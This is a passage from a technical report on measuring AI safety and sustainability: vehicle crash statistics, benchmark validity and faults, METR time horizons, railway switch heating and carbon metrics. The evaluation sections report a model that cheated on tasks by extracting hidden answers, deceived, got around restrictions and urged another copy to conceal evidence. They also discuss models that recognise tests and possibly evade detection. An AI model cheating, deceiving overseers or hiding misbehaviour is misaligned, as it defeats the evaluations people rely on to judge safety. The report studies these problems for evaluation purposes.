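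The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars, and a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. This second comparison adjusts for the car but not for whether the driver was drunk or tired.

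The serious-injury figure is the most impressive but also the most fragile. It depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count and lower the reduction to 90%. Even this many miles provide little evidence about deaths alone. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the results do not apply to driving in general because the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

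Waymo produced the main comparisons, alone or with partners, which is a reason for caution. However, it takes its crash data from reports it must file with the American road-safety regulator, and it publishes a list of the crashes so that others can repeat the analysis. The evidence for fewer injuries in the areas Waymo serves is strong, because no single correction discussed above comes close to explaining an 82% reduction.

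### Why a crash rate cannot justify the first deployment

A fleet has no driverless crash rate when it first operates without human drivers. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a serious crash about every 4.7 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is safer, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective and says it judges readiness by a separate safety case.

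A fleet's safety record also depends on the software it ran and the places it drove. An update can introduce a new fault, and a new city can have roads and weather the fleet has not encountered. A good record is still relevant after such a change, but using it as evidence requires an argument for why it still applies. It applies even less to another company's cars.

Simulation can estimate a crash rate before deployment. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 tests of the planning software from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. This is a good reason not to deploy the software. A low simulated rate would be much weaker evidence for deploying it, because the tests gave the planner perfect information about surrounding objects and the estimate depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves.

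The first deployment must therefore rely on leading metrics, none of which has reached step four of the scale. For a metric to reach that step, an operator would have to publish the metric's values for successive software versions, along with each version's later crash rate. Waymo's public tables give crash rates by city and crash type but no detector scores, so outsiders cannot check which measurements would have predicted the fleet's good record.

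## Scores for general-purpose models

The driving metrics are all designed for a fixed task and an operational design domain, but a language model, which responds to text with text, has neither. It may write a program, summarise a patient's notes or explain a recipe, and users can phrase each request in any way. Developers mostly compare these models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

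Suppose engineers at a chemical plant want a language model to read alarm messages and the operators' log, and to recommend whether to shut down a reactor. The model answered 95% of the questions on a chemical engineering exam correctly. The main hazardous error would be recommending that the reactor keep running while the pressure rises dangerously. The exam score doesn't measure how often the model would make this error, because exams contain few emergencies and give a wrong boiling point the same weight as a failure to foresee an explosion.

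Exam questions are also more clearly written than the log of a night shift, which is full of abbreviations and typing errors. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, report that language models often perform poorly on such noisy text, and that paraphrasing a request or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change the answers drastically. They also found no unified metric for robustness under real conditions.

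The plant's engineers could simplify the problem by fixing the format of the messages and allowing only two answers. They would then have a classifier, and could count its misses and false alarms on the plant's own records. They still could not prove anything about its behavior across all possible inputs, because verification tools work only on far smaller networks.

### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks establish construct validity. They used keywords and a language model to filter 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, then had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmarks.

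Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, the creators took all their tasks from data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

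Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether one model's small lead over another is due to chance.

The percentages are approximate because two experts reviewing the same paper reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A benchmark may be good even if its creators offer no evidence, but a certification body cannot assume that it is.

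*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check that could show whether several mathematics benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. If they do, their scores should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others. The check does not establish whether the ability matters for a reactor.

### Safety scores and general capability

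Some benchmarks are presented as measures of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far these benchmarks' scores reflect a model's general capability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models, and it accounts for 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the main analysis. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with all safety scores oriented so that higher means safer.

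| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
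| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. A developer can raise such a score by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

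For a safety-critical component, a high correlation with capability isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that knows more chemistry will probably give the plant fewer wrong recommendations. But the safety score then adds little to the capability score. The negative correlations are more worrying because the more capable models were worse at resisting a user's mistaken opinion. If an operator writes "probably a faulty sensor" in the log, such a model might agree when a warning is needed. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not by itself make a benchmark good.

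Their calibration results depended heavily on the formula used. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second has a score of 0.24, where lower is better.

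The sample of 26 models is small, and many belong to the same families. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low, but by the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.40 in a sample this size has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.7. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training methods may have changed the correlations. Ren and colleagues want developers to remeasure them as training methods change.

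### Faulty test tasks

A benchmark score also depends on the test tasks being correct. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults, and a model passes a task if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three software engineers check each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a function name that the task did not mention, and others checked for features that were not in the task description.

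The 138 problems were the hard ones, so this percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 are all sound, 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could legitimately solve those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that models had seen test problems or their solutions in training, which is called contamination. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human repair for one task, with exact line numbers, when given only the task's number. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic also recalled details of repairs, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lower the score and contamination raises it, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct it.

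OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken as well. Such errors can affect safety decisions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key part of one of OpenAI's risk levels, so a score that is too low could make a model appear less dangerous than it is.

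FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had similar trouble, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

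Epoch keeps most of the problems private, which protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the answers or repeating the calculation. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. A certification body would face the same tradeoff between secrecy and repeatability, and could reduce it by giving independent examiners access to a secret test.

### The harness

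A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines, among other things, what the model can remember between steps, which can change its score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize foundation. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

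The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% under the second harness, 34 points higher than its best score under the standard harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

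Press reports, including TNW's own, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so they should have compared it with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

ARC Prize now reports both scores. The score from the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the other score measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A plant operator needs a result for the exact combination of model, harness and settings that will run in the plant. A certificate that named only the model would be incomplete, because the harness and settings can change a score by 37 points.

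### Success half the time

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon. It estimates how long human experts need for each task in a suite of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

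METR (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of almost 11.

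Both reliabilities are far below what critical systems require. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands, and SIL 3 allows at most one in a thousand. At its 80% horizon, a model fails one time in five, which is twice the SIL 1 limit and 200 times the SIL 3 limit. The comparison is only rough, because a failed programming task isn't a dangerous failure. Newer models have longer horizons, but they still fail one time in five on tasks at their 80% horizon.

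The curve itself gives a sense of the distance. If *t* is the task length and *h* the 50% horizon,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply that *k* is about 0.58. Extrapolating the curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR warns that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the 50% and 80% horizons independently, and that nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the present tasks. Such an estimate would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show that expert-checked benchmarks can fall far short of that standard.

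An average success rate also doesn't distinguish tasks that a model always fails from tasks it sometimes fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model three times and taking a majority vote could help with the mixed tasks but not with those it always fails. Similarly, a majority vote across images would not help the pedestrian detector that misses the same person in every image.

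Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceive screens poorly. A model's horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle control-room displays.

#### Changes in the measurement

The estimates shift when METR changes its methods. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times; the rest are estimated. METR (2026) then fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. These changes are mostly smaller than the stated uncertainty and matter little for METR's main purpose of tracking a trend over several orders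 of magnitude, but they would matter for a pass mark.

The treatment of cheating had a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same type of harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
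| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these values a robust measurement and all results above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. For safety-critical uses, the cheating may be the most important finding. A model told to keep a reactor free of alarms could do so by raising the alarm limits, and the time horizon, however long, would not measure this behaviour.

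### Models that recognise a test

Every metric in the earlier sections relies on a component behaving the same way in a test as in use, given the same input. A network that detects pedestrians can respond differently in a test only if the images differ, but a language model may detect clues in the text that it is being tested and change its behavior.

METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This does not establish how much the awareness changed the results. But OpenAI had also shared incidents from internal use in which the model tried to deceive or get around restrictions, and one in which it attempted to make another copy conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would be more worried by a future model with far fewer of them, because that model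 might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

A falling count of bad behaviour could therefore mean that the model has improved or that it has become better at recognising when someone is watching. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell which from tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

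Silent deployment would reduce this problem for the plant because the model would receive the same inputs as in real use. Engineers could record how often the model recommended keeping the reactor running when it should have been shut down. Real emergencies are rare, so engineers would have to add simulated ones, and these would again have to be realistic enough that the model could not tell them from real ones.

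## Metrics of sustainability

"Sustainability" has four meanings in writing about AI, and they need different metrics. It can refer to the energy, hardware and water an AI system consumes, or to the resources the system saves in the infrastructure it controls. For a battery-powered device, it can mean how long the device runs without recharging. It can also mean whether people can afford, accept and maintain the system over many years.

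Railway switch heating shows how far these meanings can diverge. A switch is the movable section of track that guides a train from one line to another. Ice can block it, which delays trains and in extreme cases derails them, so railways heat their switches in winter. Sovrano and Masetti list the control of these heaters as a possible use of AI at SIL 3. The German railway Deutsche Bahn alone heats 64,000 switches, which takes up to 230 gigawatt-hours a year.

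### Energy saved by better control

Chiaradonna, Masetti and colleagues, in *Enhancing sustainability of the railway infrastructure*, simulated 24 hours at a station with 19 electrically heated switches. In their model, an unheated switch freezes when the temperature beside it is at or below both 0 °C and the dew point, the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses. Every ten minutes, a central computer receives the dew point from a weather station and turns a heater on if

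local temperature ≤ threshold, and local temperature ≤ dew point + threshold.

With a threshold of 5 °C, a local temperature of −2 °C and a dew point of −10 °C, the heater stays off because the air is too dry for ice to form.

The link between the computer and the heaters sometimes fails, and a simple controller beside the switch then has to decide alone. The study compares three policies for this situation:

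- The basic policy uses only the local temperature, so it would heat the switch in the example.
- The memory policy keeps using the last dew point it received for a limited time, then changes to the basic policy.
- The prediction policy forecasts the local temperature from past readings and heats the switch if the forecast is at or below a set limit. The forecast uses exponential smoothing, a statistical method much simpler than a neural network.

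Chiaradonna and colleagues measured energy use and the expected number of frozen minutes, totalled over all switches. Constant heating would use 3,374 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, and 19 switches frozen all day would give 27,360 frozen minutes.

All three policies used much less energy than constant heating in the 16 weather scenarios. The basic policy never beat both of the others. With the most economical settings, the memory policy used the least energy in almost every scenario. With the least favourable settings, the memory policy left switches frozen for longer than the prediction policy when the day began at −10 °C, but usually for less time when it began at 0 °C. The worst result, a total of about 2,200 frozen minutes (nearly two hours per switch), occurred in the milder weather.

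Comparing the policies by energy use alone would have been misleading. In one scenario, the prediction policy used less energy than an ideal policy that heats each switch exactly when necessary, because the prediction policy let some switches freeze. In another, the prediction policy could use slightly less energy than the memory policy, but not when frozen time was limited to 50 minutes a day.

The size of a saving also depends on the baseline. If a new policy uses 1,500 kWh a day and the existing one uses 1,600, the saving is 6% relative to the existing policy but 56% relative to constant heating. Constant heating is an unrealistic baseline for Germany. The German heaters have a combined power of 900 megawatts, so 230 GWh corresponds to only about 256 hours a year at full power.

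Frozen minutes are more closely related to danger than energy is, but they do not measure it directly. A frozen switch is harmless while no train needs it, and Chiaradonna and colleagues suggest including train traffic in future policies. The expected value also does not show how the minutes are distributed. An average of 50 could mean 50 minutes every day or 5,000 minutes on one day in a hundred, and the second case would affect many more trains at once. The model includes only failures of communication links, not broken heaters or faulty temperature sensors.

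### Running time, cost and acceptance

Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS*, define sustainability for medical devices as the period a system runs without recharging its batteries. This period equals the usable battery energy divided by the average power. They report that wearable heart monitors last about 300 hours, or less than 13 days. A monitor implanted under the skin runs for three years, almost 90 times as long, but it requires surgery, stores only certain events and detects episodes of irregular heartbeat only if they last at least two minutes. Running time is therefore meaningful only together with what the device can detect.

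This metric is of little use for switch heating. *Trading dependability and energy consumption in critical infrastructures* (Chiaradonna, Di Giandomenico and Masetti) models each controller as drawing power from the same line as its heater. A battery could keep the controller running during a power cut, but the switch would still freeze.

Economic sustainability is a system's capacity to remain affordable. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (De Martino, Lambiase et al., 2025) describes return on investment as a common metric for it. Suppose a new heating controller costs €10,000 and saves 100 kWh on each of 100 cold days a year, at €0.15 per kWh. Over ten years it saves €15,000, a return of 50%. If the controller also lets switches freeze more often and the resulting delays cost €600 a year, the return is −10%. Counting only the electricity savings would make a controller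 that loses money and increases risk look like a good investment.

Social sustainability, which De Martino and colleagues associate with fairness, transparency and well-being, has no comparable single measure. For a station, it might include whether staff can find out why a heater stayed off. De Martino and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning engineers and surveyed 203 practitioners, and found a large gap between awareness of sustainability and its systematic use in development. They report that practitioners need measurement frameworks, among other things.

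### Energy, carbon and water

An inference is one run of a trained model on one input. A hypothetical roadside version of the pedestrian detector draws 30 watts and processes ten images a second, so its energy per inference is 3 joules. If the device draws 20 watts when idle, each image adds only 1 joule. A developer could report either number as energy per inference, so the report has to state whether the figure includes idle power.

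If the model runs in a data centre, cooling and power distribution also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that each kilowatt-hour of computing requires 0.2 kWh of overhead. PUE can rise even when the centre uses less energy in total. If more efficient servers cut computing energy from 100 to 80 kWh while the overhead stays at 20 kWh, the total falls from 120 to 100 kWh but the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.25.

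Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gases emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Embodied emissions come from making and disposing of the hardware. They make up a larger share of total emissions where the electricity's carbon intensity is low.

AI systems use water mainly in data centres, which evaporate it for cooling, and in many of the power stations that generate their electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 0.5 litres on site for each kilowatt-hour of computing, has a PUE of 1.2 and buys electricity that requires 2 litres per kilowatt-hour. The total is 0.5 + 1.2 × 2 = 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, almost six times the on-site amount. Evaporative cooling can lower electricity use while raising water use, so energy and water need separate metrics. The roadside detector needs no cooling water, but the power stations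 that supply it may use some.

### The Software Carbon Intensity formula

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* combines energy, carbon intensity and embodied emissions in one score:

SCI = ((*E* × *I*) + *M*) per *R*.

*E* is the energy in kilowatt-hours, *I* is the carbon intensity of the electricity in grams per kilowatt-hour, *M* is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions, and *R* is a unit of service, such as a user, a request or a day. To calculate *M*, the developer multiplies the hardware's total embodied emissions by the share of its lifetime and the share of its capacity reserved for the software.

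The roadside detector uses 0.72 kWh a day. Let the carbon intensity be 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, and let the device have 100 kg of embodied emissions and a life of five years. If the software has the device to itself, then for one day

SCI = 0.72 × 300 + 100,000 / (5 × 365) ≈ 216 + 55 = 271 grams.

On a cleaner grid, at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the score would be 91 grams, and 60% of it would come from the hardware.

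The choice of *R* can reverse a comparison. At ten images a second, the detector emits about 0.31 milligrams per image. If its developers doubled the image rate and the power rose to 40 watts, emissions would fall to 0.20 milligrams per image but rise to 343 grams a day. A railway or road authority that runs the device all year should use the daily figure.

The specification also lets developers choose whether *I* is the average intensity of the local grid or the marginal intensity, which reflects the power stations that respond to a change in demand. If the average is 300 grams per kilowatt-hour and the marginal value is 600, the same detector scores 271 grams using the average and 487 grams using the marginal value. Developers cannot use offsets or renewable-energy certificates to lower the score.

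SCI covers the hardware that runs the software and the systems that support it, but does not credit savings elsewhere. A 30-watt computer that forecasts ice would score worse than a simpler 5-watt controller with similar hardware, even if the forecasts saved 100 kWh of heating a day, well over 100 times the computer's own consumption. One of the station's heaters draws about 7.4 kilowatts, about the same as 247 of these computers. For switch heating, the energy saved matters far more than the energy the controller consumes, and an evaluator needs to report the two separately.

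### Estimates and meters

A physical meter between a device and its power supply measures all the electricity the device uses. Software tools instead read power sensors built into the processor, or multiply the processor's rated power by its running time. These tools are convenient, especially in rented data centres where the developer cannot attach a meter, but they can leave out the electricity used by the camera and fans or lost in the power supply.

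If a tool reports 18 watts for the roadside detector while a meter shows 30, it underestimates consumption by 40%. Suppose a smaller network reduces the tool's figure to 9 watts and the meter's to 21, because the 12 watts the tool misses do not change. The tool then shows a 50% saving, but the real saving is 30%. Even a comparison on the same device can therefore be wrong, and the error may differ on other hardware.

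The Green Software Foundation encourages developers to use measured data and request it from their suppliers, but it also accepts modelled estimates and sets no maximum error for them. An evaluator should therefore check a tool's estimates against a meter on the same hardware, both idle and under load. This is much easier than validating a safety metric, because a meter gives a reference value within hours, whereas hazardous failures may take years to accumulate.

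Published figures for the energy a language model uses per query depend on the same choices. If the processors use 0.2 watt-hours on a query, idle reserve machines add 0.05 and the PUE is 1.2, a company could report 0.2 watt-hours for the processors alone or 0.3 with everything included. An average over all queries would also be a poor estimate for a long report with a hundred times as much generated text as a short answer.

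### Standards and reporting duties

ISO/IEC (2024) published the SCI method as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in March 2024. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* announces an extension that covers emissions over the whole life cycle of an AI system. The foundation ratified the extension in December 2025 and planned to submit it to ISO in the second quarter of 2026.

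Before writing the extension, the foundation's working group reviewed existing AI metrics, including the Green AI Index, EcoLogits and EnergyScore. It found that none came from a consensus process or had a route to certification. The foundation was not neutral, because it was preparing its own metric. The finding concerns how groups develop and approve metrics, not how accurate the metrics are.

The European Union's AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the consumption is unknown, they may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) proposes the foundation's new specification as a way to meet the Act's environmental provisions. The energy requirement does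 not cover purpose-built pedestrian detectors or heating controllers, and so does not apply to most AI components that might be used in a safety function.

### The energy cost of safety measures

Many safety measures use extra energy. A runtime monitor, for example, must collect a model's inputs and outputs and calculate metrics from them, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett et al., 2025) notes that large systems may need several monitors. The following table gives invented but plausible values for the roadside detector, with the same carbon intensity and embodied emissions per device as before.

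| Version | Power | SCI per day | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 30 W | 271 g | – |
| Second, identical detector | 60 W | 542 g | Covers a broken device, but both networks make the same mistakes |
| Runtime monitor on the same device | 35 W | 307 g | Can reject some wrong answers |
| Randomized smoothing with 100 copies of each image | 1,020 W | 7,400 g, without the extra hardware | Supports guarantees against very small changes |
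| Smaller network | 15 W | 163 g | May miss more people |

The SCI specification lists monitoring, redundancy and failover among the supporting systems that a calculation may include, and it requires developers to count those that contribute significantly. This is the right way to measure emissions, but it means that every safety measure in the table worsens the score, and a less reliable detector can improve it. Suppose 1,000 people pass the detector each day, and the smaller network misses 2% of them instead of 1%. It saves 108 grams of emissions but misses ten more people. The smaller network would be the better choice on SCI alone, but no safety authority would accept that exchange.

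If developers compared the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) only of versions that meet the same safety requirement, removing a necessary monitor would disqualify a version instead of improving its score. Developers would then have a reason to find the most efficient safe design.

A smaller model does not always cause more accidents. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* reports driving tests in which the choice between a low-compute detector and a full one seldom changed the collision result, and how often it did depended on the planner. How much saving energy reduces safety therefore depends on the rest of the vehicle, so a developer has to measure the effect in that vehicle.

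Redundancy can save energy. In the simulation by Chiaradonna and colleagues, at least one communication link was down for an average of eight hours a day, and the affected switches had to rely on less information. If each of the 19 switches had a backup link that drew 10 watts, the links would together use 4.6 kWh a day, as much as one heater uses in 37 minutes. If better information prevented more than 37 minutes of unnecessary heating a day, in total across the station's heaters, the backup links would reduce energy use as well as the risk of freezing. The study did not test this, but the calculation shows why an evaluator should measure the whole system before concluding that safety and sustainability conflict.

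### Metrics that join safety and energy

Published metrics that combine the two do exist, at least for switch heating. In their earlier model of the 19-switch station, Chiaradonna and colleagues define a daily cost:

cost = *C*F × *P*F + *C*E × energy.

*P*F is the probability that at least one switch freezes during the day, *C*F is the cost of such an event, and *C*E is the cost of a kilowatt-hour. A second version replaces the probability with the expected number of frozen minutes and uses a cost per minute.

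Suppose a threshold of 1 °C gives a freezing probability of 0.5 and uses 700 kWh, while a threshold of 3 °C gives a probability of 0.01 and uses 900 kWh. With *C*E = 1 and *C*F = 200, the costs are 800 and 902, so the lower threshold is better. With *C*F = 10,000, the costs are 5,700 and 1,000, so the higher threshold is better. The higher threshold becomes preferable when *C*F exceeds about 408. In the simulations, the cost first fell as the threshold rose, because fewer switches froze, and then rose because heating used more energy. A higher *C*F moved the minimum cost to a higher threshold.

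The result is reliable only if the costs are realistic. Chiaradonna and colleagues used illustrative values of 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 for *C*F. At €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, even the highest value equates to only €1,500 for a day with a frozen switch, which might cover some delays but not a derailment. The probability also does not distinguish between one switch frozen for a minute and 19 switches frozen all day.

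A limit on frozen minutes, as in the later study, fits IEC 61508 better than a sum of costs. The standard requires risk to be tolerable, so no energy saving can compensate for missing the safety target. But the limit must be derived from a safety target, and the study's 50-minute limit is not. If trains arrived at random times, 50 frozen minutes out of 27,360 would mean a frozen switch on 0.18% of arrivals, above the 0.1% limit for SIL 3 in low demand mode. This comparison is rough because a frozen switch does not always cause an accident and a busy switch is not in low demand mode.

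Researchers in Pisa have worked on this problem for at least a decade. In *A stochastic model-based approach to analyze reliable energy-saving rail road switch heating*, Basile, Chiaradonna and colleagues (2016) calculated both failure probability and energy consumption. Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico (2026) added more heating policies and more realistic weather in *Advanced definition and analysis of anti-icing methods to balance energy usage*. All these studies use simulation. According to the 2020 account of the cost function, railway operators typically provide only averages and totals, so the researchers had no field data for comparison. They wanted to compare heating policies rather than predict exact values, but an error in the weather or freezing model could still change which policy ranks first.

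In 2022, Sovrano and Masetti called sustainability metrics preliminary but gave no example of one. Masetti had already co-written studies of railway switch heating that provide an example. Those studies also support the claim that such metrics are preliminary, because nobody seems to have tested the combined metrics on a working railway.

The cost function is at step two of the four-step scale because the model's source code is public and others can repeat the calculation. To move it further, a railway could run two heating policies at similar stations for several winters and record the energy used, the minutes that switches were frozen and the trains affected. The energy comparison might be clear after one season. Derailments are too rare for such a trial to measure, so it would have to count the times a train needed a frozen switch.

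## Turning a system safety target into a metric threshold

The 50-minute limit on frozen switches did not come from a safety target, and limits on recall often don't either. A standard may cap a system's dangerous failures per hour, while the developers of its detector aim for a recall of, say, 95%. To connect the two numbers, engineers have to know how often the system relies on the detector and how single errors combine into a dangerous failure.

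### From failures per hour to errors per image

The derivation starts with a limit on how often the hazard may occur. Suppose the hypothetical car may fail to brake for a person in its path at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour of driving, the upper limit of SIL 1 for functions needed more than once a year. Engineers allot a share of this limit to each component. If the network gets half, it may cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. They then divide this share by the demand rate. At 0.1 demands per hour, the network may fail on at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ of demands.

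The last step converts failures per demand into errors per image. For simplicity, suppose the car now brakes if it detects the person in any one of the last three images, instead of two. The network misses the person in 5% of images. If the misses are independent, it misses the person in all three images with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. If they are fully dependent, it misses the same people every time, so that probability is 0.05.

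| | Independent misses | Fully dependent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing all three images | 0.0125% | 5% |
| Failures per hour at 0.1 demands per hour | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Multiple of the network's allowance | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| Recall that would meet the allowance | 96.3% | 99.995% |

The two failure rates differ by a factor of 400. If misses were independent, the developers would need only a slightly better network, but with dependent misses, the network could overlook no more than one person in 20,000.

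Real networks are somewhere in between, but even a little dependence can make missing all three images much more likely. Suppose the network fails to detect one person in 1,000 in any image, and its misses of everyone else are independent between images. Its miss rate per image can still be 5%, but it now misses all three images on 0.11% of demands, nine times as often as with full independence. Developers can avoid guessing how dependent the misses are by testing on sequences and counting the people missed in all three images.

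### Pai's method for aircraft

Ganesh Pai, who works for the company KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, carries out the whole derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. In his example, a camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft, and a network looks for No Entry signs so that the system can warn the pilots. The pilots remain the main protection, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai adapts the system and its safety limits from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. His derivation works as follows:

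1. Allot part of the limit to missed signs. The fault tree gives them 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. For an average flight of four hours, this is a tenth of the total.
2. Divide by the number of demands. An average flight encounters two signs, so the system may miss a sign with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
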